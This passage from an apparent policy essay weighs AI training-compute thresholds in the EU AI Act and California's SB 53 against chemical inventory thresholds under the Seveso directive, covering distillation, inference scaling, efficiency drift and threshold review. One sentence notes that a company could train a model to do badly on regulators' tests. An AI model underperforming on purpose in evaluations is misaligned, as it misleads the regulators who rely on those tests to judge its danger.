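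Boizard and colleagues compared students of the same teacher. A 3-billion-parameter student trained to reason scored 55.4% on open-ended mathematics, slightly more than a 14-billion-parameter student that gave short answers. The smaller student's answers were about seven times as long as those of a short-answer student of its own size, so despite having less than a quarter of the larger student's parameters, it needed roughly 1.5 times as much compute per answer.

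Another approach is to ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. DeepSeek's AIME results show how much this helps:

| Model | One answer | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 52.7% |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 80.0% |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 83.3% |

When scored on the most common of 64 answers to each problem, the 7-billion-parameter student beat its teacher, R1, which scored 79.8% with a single answer. If the answers are equally long, generating 64 with the student takes about 12 times as much compute as generating one with R1. GPT-4o gained only 4 points from the same method, because its most common answer to a hard problem was usually wrong.

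Repeated attempts are more useful when the user can tell which one worked, as an attacker trying to break into a computer usually can. Given 64 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems, R1 solved 27 (90%) at least once. With a 79.8% chance of success per attempt on every problem, it would almost certainly have solved them all. Extra attempts help with problems the model can sometimes solve, but there seem to be others it hardly ever can.

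Several copies of a model can also work together, for example by dividing up a task and checking each other's output. The agent program in Davidson and colleagues' table does something like this. Its gain was more than 10, but each task cost about 80 times as much as usual, so running several copies is not necessarily an efficient use of compute.

Even at these multiples, a single use takes very little compute compared with training. A model with about 300 billion parameters, roughly the best size for a 10^25 FLOP run, needs about 6 × 10^11 FLOP to write each token. An attempt of 100 million tokens, the length AISI has tested in simulated cyberattacks, would take about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or six millionths of the compute for the main training run.

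The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a rapid shift towards inference compute could derail regulation based on training thresholds. He distinguished between compute used to serve customers and compute used to generate material for further training. A sufficiently broad count of training compute would include the compute used to generate training material, because it helps make the model, but not the compute used to serve customers, which depends on what users do after the developer has finished counting.

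In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that neither the EU's AI Act nor President Biden's revoked executive order attached any duty to inference compute. He suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10^24 in one that uses more inference. This hundredfold difference is illustrative, not measured, and the AIME results suggest that it would vary greatly between tasks. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for a first screening.

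### Do large training runs still come first?

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept all this evidence and still expect the largest training runs to reach new capabilities first, because distillation requires a strong teacher model and post-training works best on a strong base model.

The evidence for this is strongest for distillation. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) used a DeepSeek model to write corrections for weaker students, and dropped any problem the teacher could not solve because there was no correct solution to train on. None of DeepSeek's six students matched R1 on any of the three tests above, and none of Boizard and colleagues' students matched their teacher's average score in any category.

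But this limit applies only to what a student can learn by imitation. DeepSeek gave its students no reinforcement learning after distillation, and says adding it could improve them substantially. A student might then outperform its teacher on some tasks.

Reinforcement learning needs a reasonably capable model to start with, because the model needs some successes to learn from. A model with a 15% chance of solving a problem has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. With a 0.1% chance, it would usually fail all 16 attempts and learn nothing. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME, while models with 32 billion or more did.

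However, good training data can apparently make up for some of a model's missing size. DeepSeek later trained a different 7-billion-parameter model, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, and it scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

The largest training run probably doesn't always reach a new level of capability first, either. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but probably used less training compute. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on AIME, although its main run used only a third of the EU's threshold for training compute. R1 came out after o1, so it could be a smaller run catching up with a larger one, but OpenAI has not published o1's training compute.

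The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that new capabilities tend to come first from developers who have strong base models and plenty of compute for experiments and post-training. Those developers' models will usually exceed a compute threshold set well below the largest runs. But a regulator who tests a model only at the end of its main training run may miss capabilities that post-training adds later. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in about eight days of post-training on 512 chips.

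## How much worse a proxy is training compute than chemical inventory?

Any answer is rough, because engineers measure how far away a chemical can do harm, while AI researchers measure what a model can do. Metres and benchmark scores have no common unit. But for both proxies, we can ask by what factor the required quantity can vary for a fixed level of potential harm.

For chlorine, the fixed level might be a dangerous concentration 100 metres from the tank. For AI, it might be a given score on a combined index of benchmarks, and the quantity is the compute needed to train a model that reaches it. In the formula H = k × Q^b, the quantity needed for a fixed H is

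Q = (H / k)^(1/b)

Anything that changes k, such as the wind or a better training method, therefore changes the quantity needed. The *spread* is the ratio of the largest such quantity to the smallest. Quantity would be a perfect proxy if the spread were 1, but with a spread of 100, a threshold that is right for one case could be 100 times too high for another.

A hundredfold spread is serious for both proxies. It changes the reach of a toxic cloud about tenfold. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, 100 times the compute adds about 0.77 units, roughly three-quarters of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It also lets a model complete tasks about 17 times as long.

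### Similar curves with different support

Both quantities have diminishing returns. Ten times as much of a chemical causes harm roughly two to four times as far away, depending on the type of accident, and ten times the compute lets a model complete tasks that are about four times as long. If only the shape of these relationships mattered, training compute would be about as good a proxy as chemical inventory.

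However, the cube-root law for explosions follows from the way energy spreads through a volume, so an engineer can apply it to a bigger explosion than anyone has tested. The curves for AI have no such theory behind them. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker points out that researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Regulators also want to know what will happen several orders of magnitude beyond the data, where such curves are least reliable. She acknowledges that some abilities scale more regularly than others, and that code generation has followed a fairly predictable power law over ten orders of magnitude of compute.

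Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, accept that their case depends on the same curves. They write that compute might stop being a useful proxy if a new approach to AI replaced deep learning and the curves no longer held.

### How long a 100-fold error takes

The Environmental Protection Agency's dispersion model gave a spread of about 100-fold for toxic gases between moderate weather in a city and very stable air over open country. The spread for compute at any one date may be no larger. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found differences of up to 61-fold between developers. Distillation can produce a gap of similar size in one step. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

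Even if hazard varied as much for a given quantity of a chemical as for a given amount of compute, compute would be the worse proxy. Weather affects every tank in the area, so on a given night a ten-tonne release of chlorine reaches further than a one-tonne release, all else being equal. A developer's skill affects only its own models, so a model trained with less compute can outperform one trained with more. DeepSeek-V3, for example, beat Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute.

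The larger difference between the proxies is that the spread for chlorine doesn't grow. Better experiments may correct the published figure for its toxicity, but the gas itself is the same every year. The compute needed for a given capability falls by some factor g each year, so the time it takes to fall by a total factor S is

t = ln S / ln g

For S = 100 and g = 3, this is 4.61 / 1.10, or about 4.2 years. The table shows the results for three of the published rates. The last column applies each rate to the period from August 2024, when the EU's AI Act entered into force, to October 2026.

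| Yearly factor | Tenfold fall | 100-fold fall | Total fall since August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 11-fold |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 50-fold |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 420-fold |

So if the middle rate has held, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when the Act entered into force now takes about 2 × 10^23. The highest rate is less plausible over such a long period, because it partly reflects the one-off switch to reasoning models.

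Even at the lowest rate, inspectors enforcing an international agreement would have to monitor more and more chips to detect a given capability, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out.

The dates in the table are much less certain than the arithmetic behind them. Epoch AI found that published estimates of the yearly fall, including their error ranges, run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. A 100-fold fall would take 48 years at the lowest rate and ten months at the highest. When Ho and colleagues included only the models with the most efficient methods at each date, their central estimate rose from 6 to 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

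Three estimates listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also support the slower rates, at about 3 to 4 times a year. One uses the fall in the prices of open models, minus the part that came from cheaper hardware.

Drift can multiply the differences between developers. If one developer's methods are ten times as efficient as another's when lawmakers set a threshold, a further tenfold improvement brings the total spread to 100. At 3 times a year, that takes 2.1 years, compared with 4.2 years from drift alone. But it would be wrong to multiply the 61-fold gap by the fastest drift estimates, because some of the measured drift comes from efficient developers catching up with inefficient ones.

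A fixed threshold also catches more models each year as developers use more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, though these projections are a year and a half old. The extra models need not be false positives, since a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2024. But the regulator will have far more models to examine, while a growing number of equally capable models stay below the threshold.

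### A tank can empty only once

A site that stores ten tonnes of chlorine can release at most ten tonnes, so an engineer can calculate a worst case without knowing about the valves or the wind. Training compute provides no such ceiling, because the developer trains the model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone else can do the same with their own chips. A training run of 10^25 FLOP uses as much compute as about 170,000 long cyberattack attempts by the resulting model.

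Chemical law adds up every tonne on a site, so ten tanks count ten times as much as one. A compute threshold counts a model once, however many copies are running. Ansari found that the UK's code of practice for frontier AI, like the European and American rules he compared, does not cover compute used after training. A developer also could not count that compute before release, whereas a site operator knows the size of its tanks.

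Hooker raises a related problem with systems made of several models. One model may pass its output to the next, or several may vote on an answer. Each model could be below the threshold while the system as a whole is much more capable. The laws she reviewed did not specify whether to add up the compute of all the models.

The cost of chips and electricity also limits what a model can do, and some problems remain out of reach however long it works on them. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord suggests that a model at the level of GPT-4, given 100,000 times the usual amount of compute, might be unable to make good use of most of it. These limits depend on the user and the task, so a regulator cannot work them out from the number of operations used in training.

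### Ten tonnes of what?

Chemical regulators look at the quantity only after they know the substance. The Seveso directive's lower-tier threshold for heavy fuel oil is 2.5 million times the one for the most toxic dioxins, so a law with a single threshold for all chemicals would be useless.

The compute thresholds now in force work much like that single threshold, since the European and Californian laws each set one figure regardless of what the model learned during training. This is less absurd than it would be for chemicals, because general-purpose language models resemble one another much more than dioxin resembles fuel oil. Most are Transformers trained on large amounts of text and code. Ignoring the type of model therefore probably introduces an error far smaller than a factor of a million, though nobody has measured it.

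President Biden's executive order, since revoked, made one distinction between types of model. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of DNA and proteins, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure. Heim and Koessler write that specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. They are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for such tools, because data quality matters more and researchers know much less about how the tools' abilities grow with scale.

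Hooker thinks this lower threshold may have been set in the wrong place. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM used about six times the threshold amount of compute but did not seem clearly more dangerous than earlier models. Developers could also easily avoid the rule by keeping the biological share of their training data below half. Galactica-120B, a model trained on scientific material, can work with biological sequences, but the lower threshold would probably not have applied to it because those sequences were not its main training data.

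A chemist can test whether a tank contains chlorine, and an operator cannot change how the chlorine is classified by storing it beside a tank of water. But an AI model's type is a matter of degree, and the developer partly controls it. Regulators would therefore find it hard to copy the chemical approach, even if they knew which types of model were most dangerous.

### Who can count it, and when

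Compute comes closest to matching tonnage in how easily it can be measured. A developer can report compute early, just as a site operator can report tonnage, and outsiders can check both figures. Compute also gives some indication of the developer's resources. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a rather low rental price.

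But there is less agreement about which operations count toward training compute than about what a tonne of chlorine is. Hooker warned in 2024 that none of the policies explained how to measure compute in practice, and mixture-of-experts models were one of her examples. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which is such a model, counting every parameter for every token, rather than only those used, would raise the total from just under the EU threshold to above even the American ones. That count is wrong if the law means operations actually performed, but a vague rule leaves room for dispute.

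Once the rules for counting compute are clear, the remaining errors should be small. Heim and Koessler argue that the finer details of counting are not critical when the compute used in large training runs grows about fourfold a year. An error of 10% or 20% is trivial next to the 50-fold drift that the middle estimate implies since 2024. Regulators can find out fairly accurately how much compute a developer used but still know little about how dangerous the model is.

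The measures that predict danger better are harder to obtain. Small changes in a question's wording can considerably change a model's test results, and a company could deliberately train a model to do badly on regulators' tests. Effective compute would in principle remove the drift, but its value depends on the test used to compare models, and checking it may require access to a company's trade secrets. Heim and Koessler recommend against using it in regulation for now.

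### The case for compute and the case against it

Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. Each link loses information, and they do not claim that compute predicts risk well. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three correlations is 0.9 and that their errors are independent. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.9³, or about 0.73, and compute explains only about half the variation in risk. If each correlation is 0.8, compute explains about a quarter.

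They argue that nothing else works better as a first filter, because the alternatives cost too much or come too late. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) makes the same case from the point of view of small companies. Without a filter, regulators would have to test every new model for dangerous capabilities, and would run thousands of expensive tests on models that obviously pose no such danger. The number of users can't replace compute as the filter, because it is unknown until after release.

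Hooker objects to any fixed threshold for compute. She argues that fixed thresholds work well where the underlying relationship is stable and well understood, as with blood-alcohol limits for drivers or birth weights that call for extra medical care. Chlorine meets this condition, but in her view the relationship between compute and performance changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work well. Among models with no more than 13 billion parameters, the best score on one public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She also notes that none of the policies justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

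Hooker adds that two models can use the same compute even though only one has had safety training. Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter and leave this difference to later tests. They say Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and describes the existing rules inaccurately.

Both sides have affiliations worth knowing about, though these don't make their arguments wrong. Hooker was head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that develops language models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* draws on her essay to advise policymakers. Heim and Koessler worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies how to regulate such companies.

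Hooker has so far been more accurate about how quickly the relationship would change. Heim and Koessler expected any shift to be gradual, and thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. Transformer wrote that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. A year later, GPT-5 was far more capable than GPT-4.5, although it was probably trained with less compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and the compute used to answer have become more important.

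But these events have not produced a better filter that regulators can apply before training. Hooker would keep compute as one of several measures in an index, and Heim and Koessler agree that regulators will very likely have to update any threshold. Neither side believes compute is a good proxy for risk, so they disagree mainly about whether regulators can keep revising a bad proxy quickly enough. The EU's figure hasn't changed since 2024, which favours Hooker's view.

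*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found no consensus in the literature on compute thresholds. Some researchers support well-designed thresholds, some would avoid them, and others would use them only alongside measures closer to the actual risk.

### Does the accident record excuse compute?

Chemical inventory also predicts casualties poorly. Wilson found no relationship between the amount of gas released and the number of deaths in about 15 serious accidents. A supporter of compute thresholds might say that chemical regulators have used a poor proxy for decades, so AI regulators can too.

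No single quantity measured in advance can account for the circumstances of an accident or an attack. Critics sometimes reject training compute because it cannot predict how much harm a model will do, but by that standard regulators would also have to abandon the Seveso thresholds for chemical inventories.

Inventory is still the better proxy. It predicts an intermediate step, the reach of the cloud, through physical laws that don't change. Planners can then use a map of nearby homes and records of the local wind to fill in much of what inventory leaves out. Compute predicts its own intermediate step, capability, less reliably, and the relationship between the two shifts every year. AI regulators also have no equivalent of the map or the wind records for the later steps. They rarely know how many people want to misuse a model or how many computer networks it could break into.

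The errors also behave differently over time. Wind direction varies from one accident to the next, but the pattern of winds at a site changes little from year to year, so a planner can allow for it. Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. A regulator could lower the threshold to compensate, but would have to guess the rate. If the regulator lowers it threefold each year and the compute needed actually falls sixfold, the remaining error doubles every year and reaches 100-fold in 6.6 years.

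### How much of the gap is known

When lawmakers set a threshold, the spread for compute is probably about as large as the spread for chlorine. If methods improve by a factor of 3 to 6 each year, drift then adds another factor of 100 within about three to four years. The evidence is much better for some parts of this estimate than for others.

Researchers have measured chlorine concentrations in field trials, and they have benchmark scores and published training details for many open models. The model data leave little doubt that some recent models match older ones with far less compute. The 100-fold spread for toxic gases, by contrast, comes from a calculation for two chosen sets of conditions, and other conditions would give a different factor.

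The rate of drift is inferred from a limited set of models. With Anson Ho's range of 2 to 50 times a year, a 100-fold fall could take from 1.2 to 6.6 years. Applying the same rate to dangerous capabilities requires a further inference, because the results of the best cyber tests don't include how much compute the models used. Even if the rate is right, the danger from a given capability may fall as companies fix their software and governments prepare for attacks. Heim and Koessler therefore treat efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall.

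No one can yet quantify how harm grows with capability or with the number of copies of a model in use. A thousand copies might do a thousand times the damage of one if each can attack a different small company, or no more damage than one copy if they all fail at the same step. Until researchers can estimate this, they can't say how many times worse compute is than tonnes as a proxy for harm itself.

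## What would make a quantity threshold defensible?

Tonnes predict deaths badly, and the Seveso thresholds have still been useful for decades. A threshold can therefore be defensible without being accurate. Much depends on how the regulator chose the number, how quickly it can change the number, and what the law demands of anyone above it. Six tests cover these points:

1. Does the number correspond to a stated level of harm?
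2. Is there evidence linking the quantity to that harm?
3. Does the margin for error reflect the cost of missing a dangerous case and the cost of catching a harmless one?
4. Does the regulator review the number as often as the link changes?
5. Can the regulator reach dangerous cases below the number in some other way?
6. Are the duties light enough for a rough screen?

The 166 experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed in autumn 2024 would probably accept most of this list. They generally agreed that thresholds should be justified, future-proof and open to outside verification, and should account for uncertainty, but they did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold.

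### A stated level of harm

When a regulator states the harm a threshold is based on, other people can check the number. Wilson set the chlorine threshold at 10 tonnes because he calculated that this much could endanger one square kilometre. An engineer with better data on chlorine clouds could show that the threshold should be 5 or 20 tonnes.

Some industries go further and state how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

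The Seveso thresholds only partly pass this test. Some of the advisers' calculations started from a level of harm, but legislators changed many of the resulting figures to limit the number of sites or to reach a compromise. The directive does not state what distance or number of casualties any of its thresholds represents.

There is less on record to justify the AI thresholds. The European Commission explained in a December 2023 Q&A that 10^25 FLOP captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that lawmakers probably chose the figure to match the leading models when they drafted the law. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's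 position.

President Biden's executive order gave no reason for its threshold of 10^26 operations. It used the figure as a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce defined better criteria, and President Trump revoked the order before that happened. California and New York later put the same number into their laws, and no official explanation for it is known.

Cost may have played a part. In early 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that a training run on Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $10 million at the 10^25 threshold and $104 million at 10^26, including a 50% allowance for failed runs (Clark, *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*). Very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run at that time. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, included a cost of $100 million in its threshold, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

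All these reasons concern which developers the law should cover, and none is based on a specific level of harm. A critic therefore cannot show that the 10^25 threshold is wrong, only that it covers more or fewer models than the critic thinks it should.

A regulator could supply the missing reason by working backwards, as Wilson did. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a limit on risk, for example that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Analysts would then work out which capabilities would break that limit. The regulator could go a step further and estimate the least compute an efficient developer would need to reach those capabilities. Every step would involve guesswork, since Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, but the guesses would be written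 down and could be corrected with better evidence.

### Evidence and the margin for error

Theory and field trials both link the quantity of chlorine to how far a cloud of it spreads. The evidence for such a link is weaker for broad categories of poison and does not hold for reactions that nobody foresaw. Good evidence links training compute to general capability, and some evidence links it to hazardous knowledge, but nobody has measured how harm grows with either capability or hazardous knowledge.

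Weak evidence calls for a wider margin, and the right width depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Suppose that a needless examination costs E, that missing a dangerous model costs M, and that a model has a probability p of being dangerous. Examining it is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × E, or p > E / (E + M)

If missing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as examining a safe one, the regulator should examine any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

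To turn this into a number of operations, the regulator also needs to know how much developers differ in the compute they need. Suppose a typical developer needs 10^25 FLOP to reach some dangerous capability, and 95% of developers need between a tenth and ten times that amount, which is the 100-fold spread estimated earlier. If the variation follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP misses half of the developers who train with just enough compute to reach the capability, while a threshold of 10^24 misses about one in 40. A regulator who wants to miss very few dangerous models must therefore set the threshold well below the typical requirement, and examine many harmless models as a result.

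Legislators setting chemical thresholds worried mostly about covering harmless sites. Wood explains that the ordinary threshold for petrol's category would have brought petrol stations under the directive, at a cost that nobody considered reasonable. Raising the threshold for petrol avoided this. Nobody seems to have estimated how many dangerous depots the higher threshold would miss.

Erben and colleagues make a similar argument about AI. They recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because the lower threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for a regulator to examine thoroughly.

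The number of models above 10^25 has grown. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 that developers had publicly announced. No complete count for 2026 has been found, and any count would be uncertain because many developers keep their compute secret. Erben and colleagues forecast the total for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with error ranges that ran from 25 models to about 2,000. A regulator could hardly use such a wide range to decide how many staff to hire. In 2024, Clark predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected.

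Examining a harmless model takes staff time and may delay the examination of a dangerous one. But the case for raising the threshold is incomplete, because Erben and colleagues do not estimate the harm that could come from models a higher threshold would miss. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, performed close to a leading closed model on AISI's short cyber tasks, yet it would fall below a threshold of 10^26 by a factor of ten.

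### Should the threshold fall or rise?

Erben and colleagues ask whether the aim of a threshold is to learn what is coming from the newest models or to cover every model with a given capability. The two aims move the threshold in opposite directions.

To keep covering the same capability, the threshold must fall as training methods improve:

T(t) = T₀ / g^t

Here T₀ is the starting threshold, t is the time in years and g is the yearly efficiency factor used earlier. To keep covering only the leading models, the threshold must rise with the largest training run:

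T(t) = f × L₀ × r^t

where L₀ is the largest run at the start, r is its yearly growth and f is a fixed fraction. Erben and colleagues suggest a fraction of one tenth.

The table starts both lines at 10^25 FLOP in August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force. It uses g = 3, the lower of the two main estimates, and r = 5.

| Date | Same capability | Same fraction of the largest run | Ratio between them |
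|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| August 2025 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 | 15 |
| August 2026 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 225 |
| August 2027 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3,375 |

The ratio grows by a factor of g × r each year, as does the effective compute of the largest runs. If g is 6, the ratio after two years is 900. By August 2026, V4-Pro's main training run was at about nine times the falling line and 1/26 of the rising one. The EU's actual threshold, still at 10^25, was far from both lines.

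Each rule has practical problems. A falling threshold catches old models that have not changed. Meta's Llama 3 70B came out in April 2024 after training with about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It would have been below the threshold on release and above it by August 2025, without becoming more capable. The regulator could avoid this by judging each model against the threshold in force when its training finished, and checking again if anyone retrains it with newer methods. Erben and colleagues mention a rule based on development dates but worry that it would make the law much more complicated.

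The larger problem with a falling threshold is that it covers more and more models, both because the threshold drops and because compute gets cheaper. Erben and colleagues would therefore lower the threshold only as a last resort and use other laws to deal with capabilities as they spread.

To set the rising threshold, the regulator needs to know the size of the largest run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. One tenth of that is 5 × 10^25, half the figure that Erben and colleagues recommend. There are no public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. The Commission could use the figures that companies must report to it, but a company could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose and when. The developer with the largest run would raise the threshold for everyone, which would exempt its own smaller models from the heavier duties.

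A rising threshold is also defensible only if a capability worth examining in 2024 needs less attention once many developers have it. Erben and colleagues suggest this might be true because society adapts and newer models may help people defend against older ones. That is plausible for software vulnerabilities, which companies can fix, but less convincing for biological weapons. More people can also misuse a capability once it is cheap. A rising threshold gives early warning of dangers, but it protects people only if somebody acts on the warning before smaller developers catch up.

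The AI Act does not settle which aim comes first. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which suggests that the threshold should rise as models improve. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to cover a fixed level of capability. More efficient hardware puts more models above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the most advanced ones.

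One solution is to use two thresholds, as the Seveso directive does. Developers above the higher, rising threshold would have the full set of duties, while those between the two would only have to notify the regulator and report a few standard test results. The EU already has a second threshold for another purpose. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings duties on documentation and copyright but no tests for danger. Because the gap between the two thresholds would widen about fifteenfold a year, the duties for developers in between would have to be very light.

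### Who can change the number, and how quickly

The review interval depends on how much error a regulator will accept. If the threshold should fall by a factor g each year, it takes

t = ln 2 / ln g

years for an unchanged number to become twice as high as it should be. That is about 7.6 months if g is 3 and 4.6 months if g is 6. A threshold that should rise fivefold each year is out by a factor of two after about 5 months. Erben and colleagues propose reviews twice a year, which fits these figures, and note that leading developers' compute roughly doubles in six months.

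Chemical law can change far more slowly than rules on AI compute because the physics stays the same. The EU adopted its three Seveso directives in 1982, 1996 and 2012. The Commission can adapt most of the current directive's technical annexes by itself, but changing the thresholds takes new legislation. Wood warns that lawmakers may ignore a needed correction when reopening the directive is politically impossible. After a fireworks depot exploded in the Dutch city of Enschede in May 2000, experts found that the directive's explosive categories did not properly describe the hazards of stored fireworks. The EU corrected this in 2003. That was a long wait for people living near fireworks depots, but chlorine's thresholds did not become less accurate in the meantime.

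On paper, the AI Act gives the Commission a much better way to change its threshold, because a delegated act needs no new law. The European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators this way. It has had this power for more than two years, apparently without using it to change the threshold.

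California's SB 53 gives its government less freedom. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change the threshold. The recommendation could cover the metric as well as the value, as Bommasani and colleagues advised. But if g is 6, the threshold could be six times too high before the first new bill is drafted.

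Indexing the threshold would avoid these delays, but chemical law shows how that can go wrong. The Seveso categories depend on a separate EU system for classifying chemicals, so a substance's threshold changes automatically when that system reclassifies it. Chromium trioxide, which electroplating firms use, moved from "toxic" to "very toxic". This cut its lower-tier threshold from 50 tonnes to 5 and threatened to bring many sites under the rules that the industry said were not major hazards. Even if the industry was right, the authorities could not restore the old threshold without new legislation. They could ease the duties of individual upper-tier sites, but not of lower-tier ones.

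An automatic formula for compute could go wrong in the same way if an estimate of g were wrong. If reviews are scheduled instead, developers can time their training around them. Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert body that continuously monitors the link between compute and capability. They would also have it publish a non-binding forecast of the threshold, because a training run can last two to six months and its developer needs to know which rules will apply at the end. Such a body would need skilled staff even in years when it didn't change the threshold.

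### Dangerous cases below the threshold

Any threshold for a poor proxy will miss some dangerous cases, so the regulator needs another way to reach them. In the United States, the Clean Air Act provides one by imposing a general duty on anyone who handles an extremely hazardous substance to identify the dangers and prevent releases. The duty applies at any quantity, whether or not the substance is on the EPA's list. But it does not require a company to file anything, so the EPA may learn of a site only after an accident.

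The Seveso directive relies more on classification. Wood describes how authorities deal with hazardous waste, whose composition may change between deliveries. Experts judge each case from the waste's origin, tests and practical experience. This helps less with unforeseen reactions than with mixtures somebody has already noticed.

For AI, the EU again has the stronger law, because the Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP. Annex XIII lists the criteria for this decision, including parameter count, dataset size, benchmark results and how widely people use the model. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a model that does not meet the numerical thresholds.

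This power exists for models like V4-Pro, whose main training run was just below the threshold. SB 53 has no equivalent power, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations falls outside its definition of a frontier model, regardless of the model's capabilities.

A second route works only if the Commission or its panel finds the dangerous models below the threshold without being notified of them. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing each model's test scores with its reported compute and investigating models that score unusually well for their compute. They intended this mainly to expose false reports, but it would also find efficient developers and models that had learned from stronger ones.

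### Duties that suit a rough screen

A less accurate threshold should impose lighter requirements on those above it. The Seveso directive follows this principle reasonably well, because only upper-tier sites need a full safety report.

The AI Act has no equivalent of the lower tier for dangerous capabilities, and all its systemic-risk duties begin at 10^25 FLOP. These duties go well beyond what a screening threshold needs to trigger, though a provider can contest its classification and most companies training at that scale can afford to comply. SB 53 fits the principle better, because small developers above its threshold have only reporting duties.

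Koessler and colleagues would use compute to identify the models that deserve a closer look and some precautions, then use capability tests to decide whether a developer needs further safeguards before it continues. Most of the experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey also rejected compute as the sole test of unacceptable risk. However, they answered before most developers had adopted the new reasoning methods, and only 116 of the 166 completed the whole questionnaire.

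A legal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, also treats the threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. It suggests that courts could use training compute as evidence too, for instance when deciding whether a developer should have foreseen some harm. That might be reasonable if compute is one fact among many, but it is too rough a screen to weigh heavily in deciding who was at fault.

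Barnett goes much further and uses compute as a limit. Under the international agreement he analyses, governments would prohibit training above a set amount of compute and move AI chips into monitored data centres. The limit could then block a useful model (a false positive) or permit one that causes a catastrophe (a false negative). Governments would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, which would address one weakness of compute thresholds by slowing the fall in the compute needed for a given capability. But these restrictions would have very serious drawbacks, and Barnett accepts that they could be hard to enforce.

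### Alternatives to raw compute

Bommasani and colleagues ask three practical questions about any metric: how early a developer can know its value, how easily people can agree on a measurement, and whether outsiders can check it. Raw compute does well on all three, which explains much of its popularity. The alternatives are more closely related to the danger but do worse on at least one of the three questions.

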